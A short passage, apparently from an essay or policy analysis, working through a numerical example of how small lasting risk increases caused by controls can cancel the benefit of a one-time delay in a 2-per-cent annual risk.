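Small but lasting harms from the controls can cancel the benefit, because the delay happens once and the harms may continue for decades. In the 2 per cent example, a one-year delay in which nothing is done has no net benefit if the controls also raise the risk in each of the remaining 18 years to 2.11 per cent. For a delay of two and a half months, an increase to 2.02 per cent is enough to cancel the benefit.
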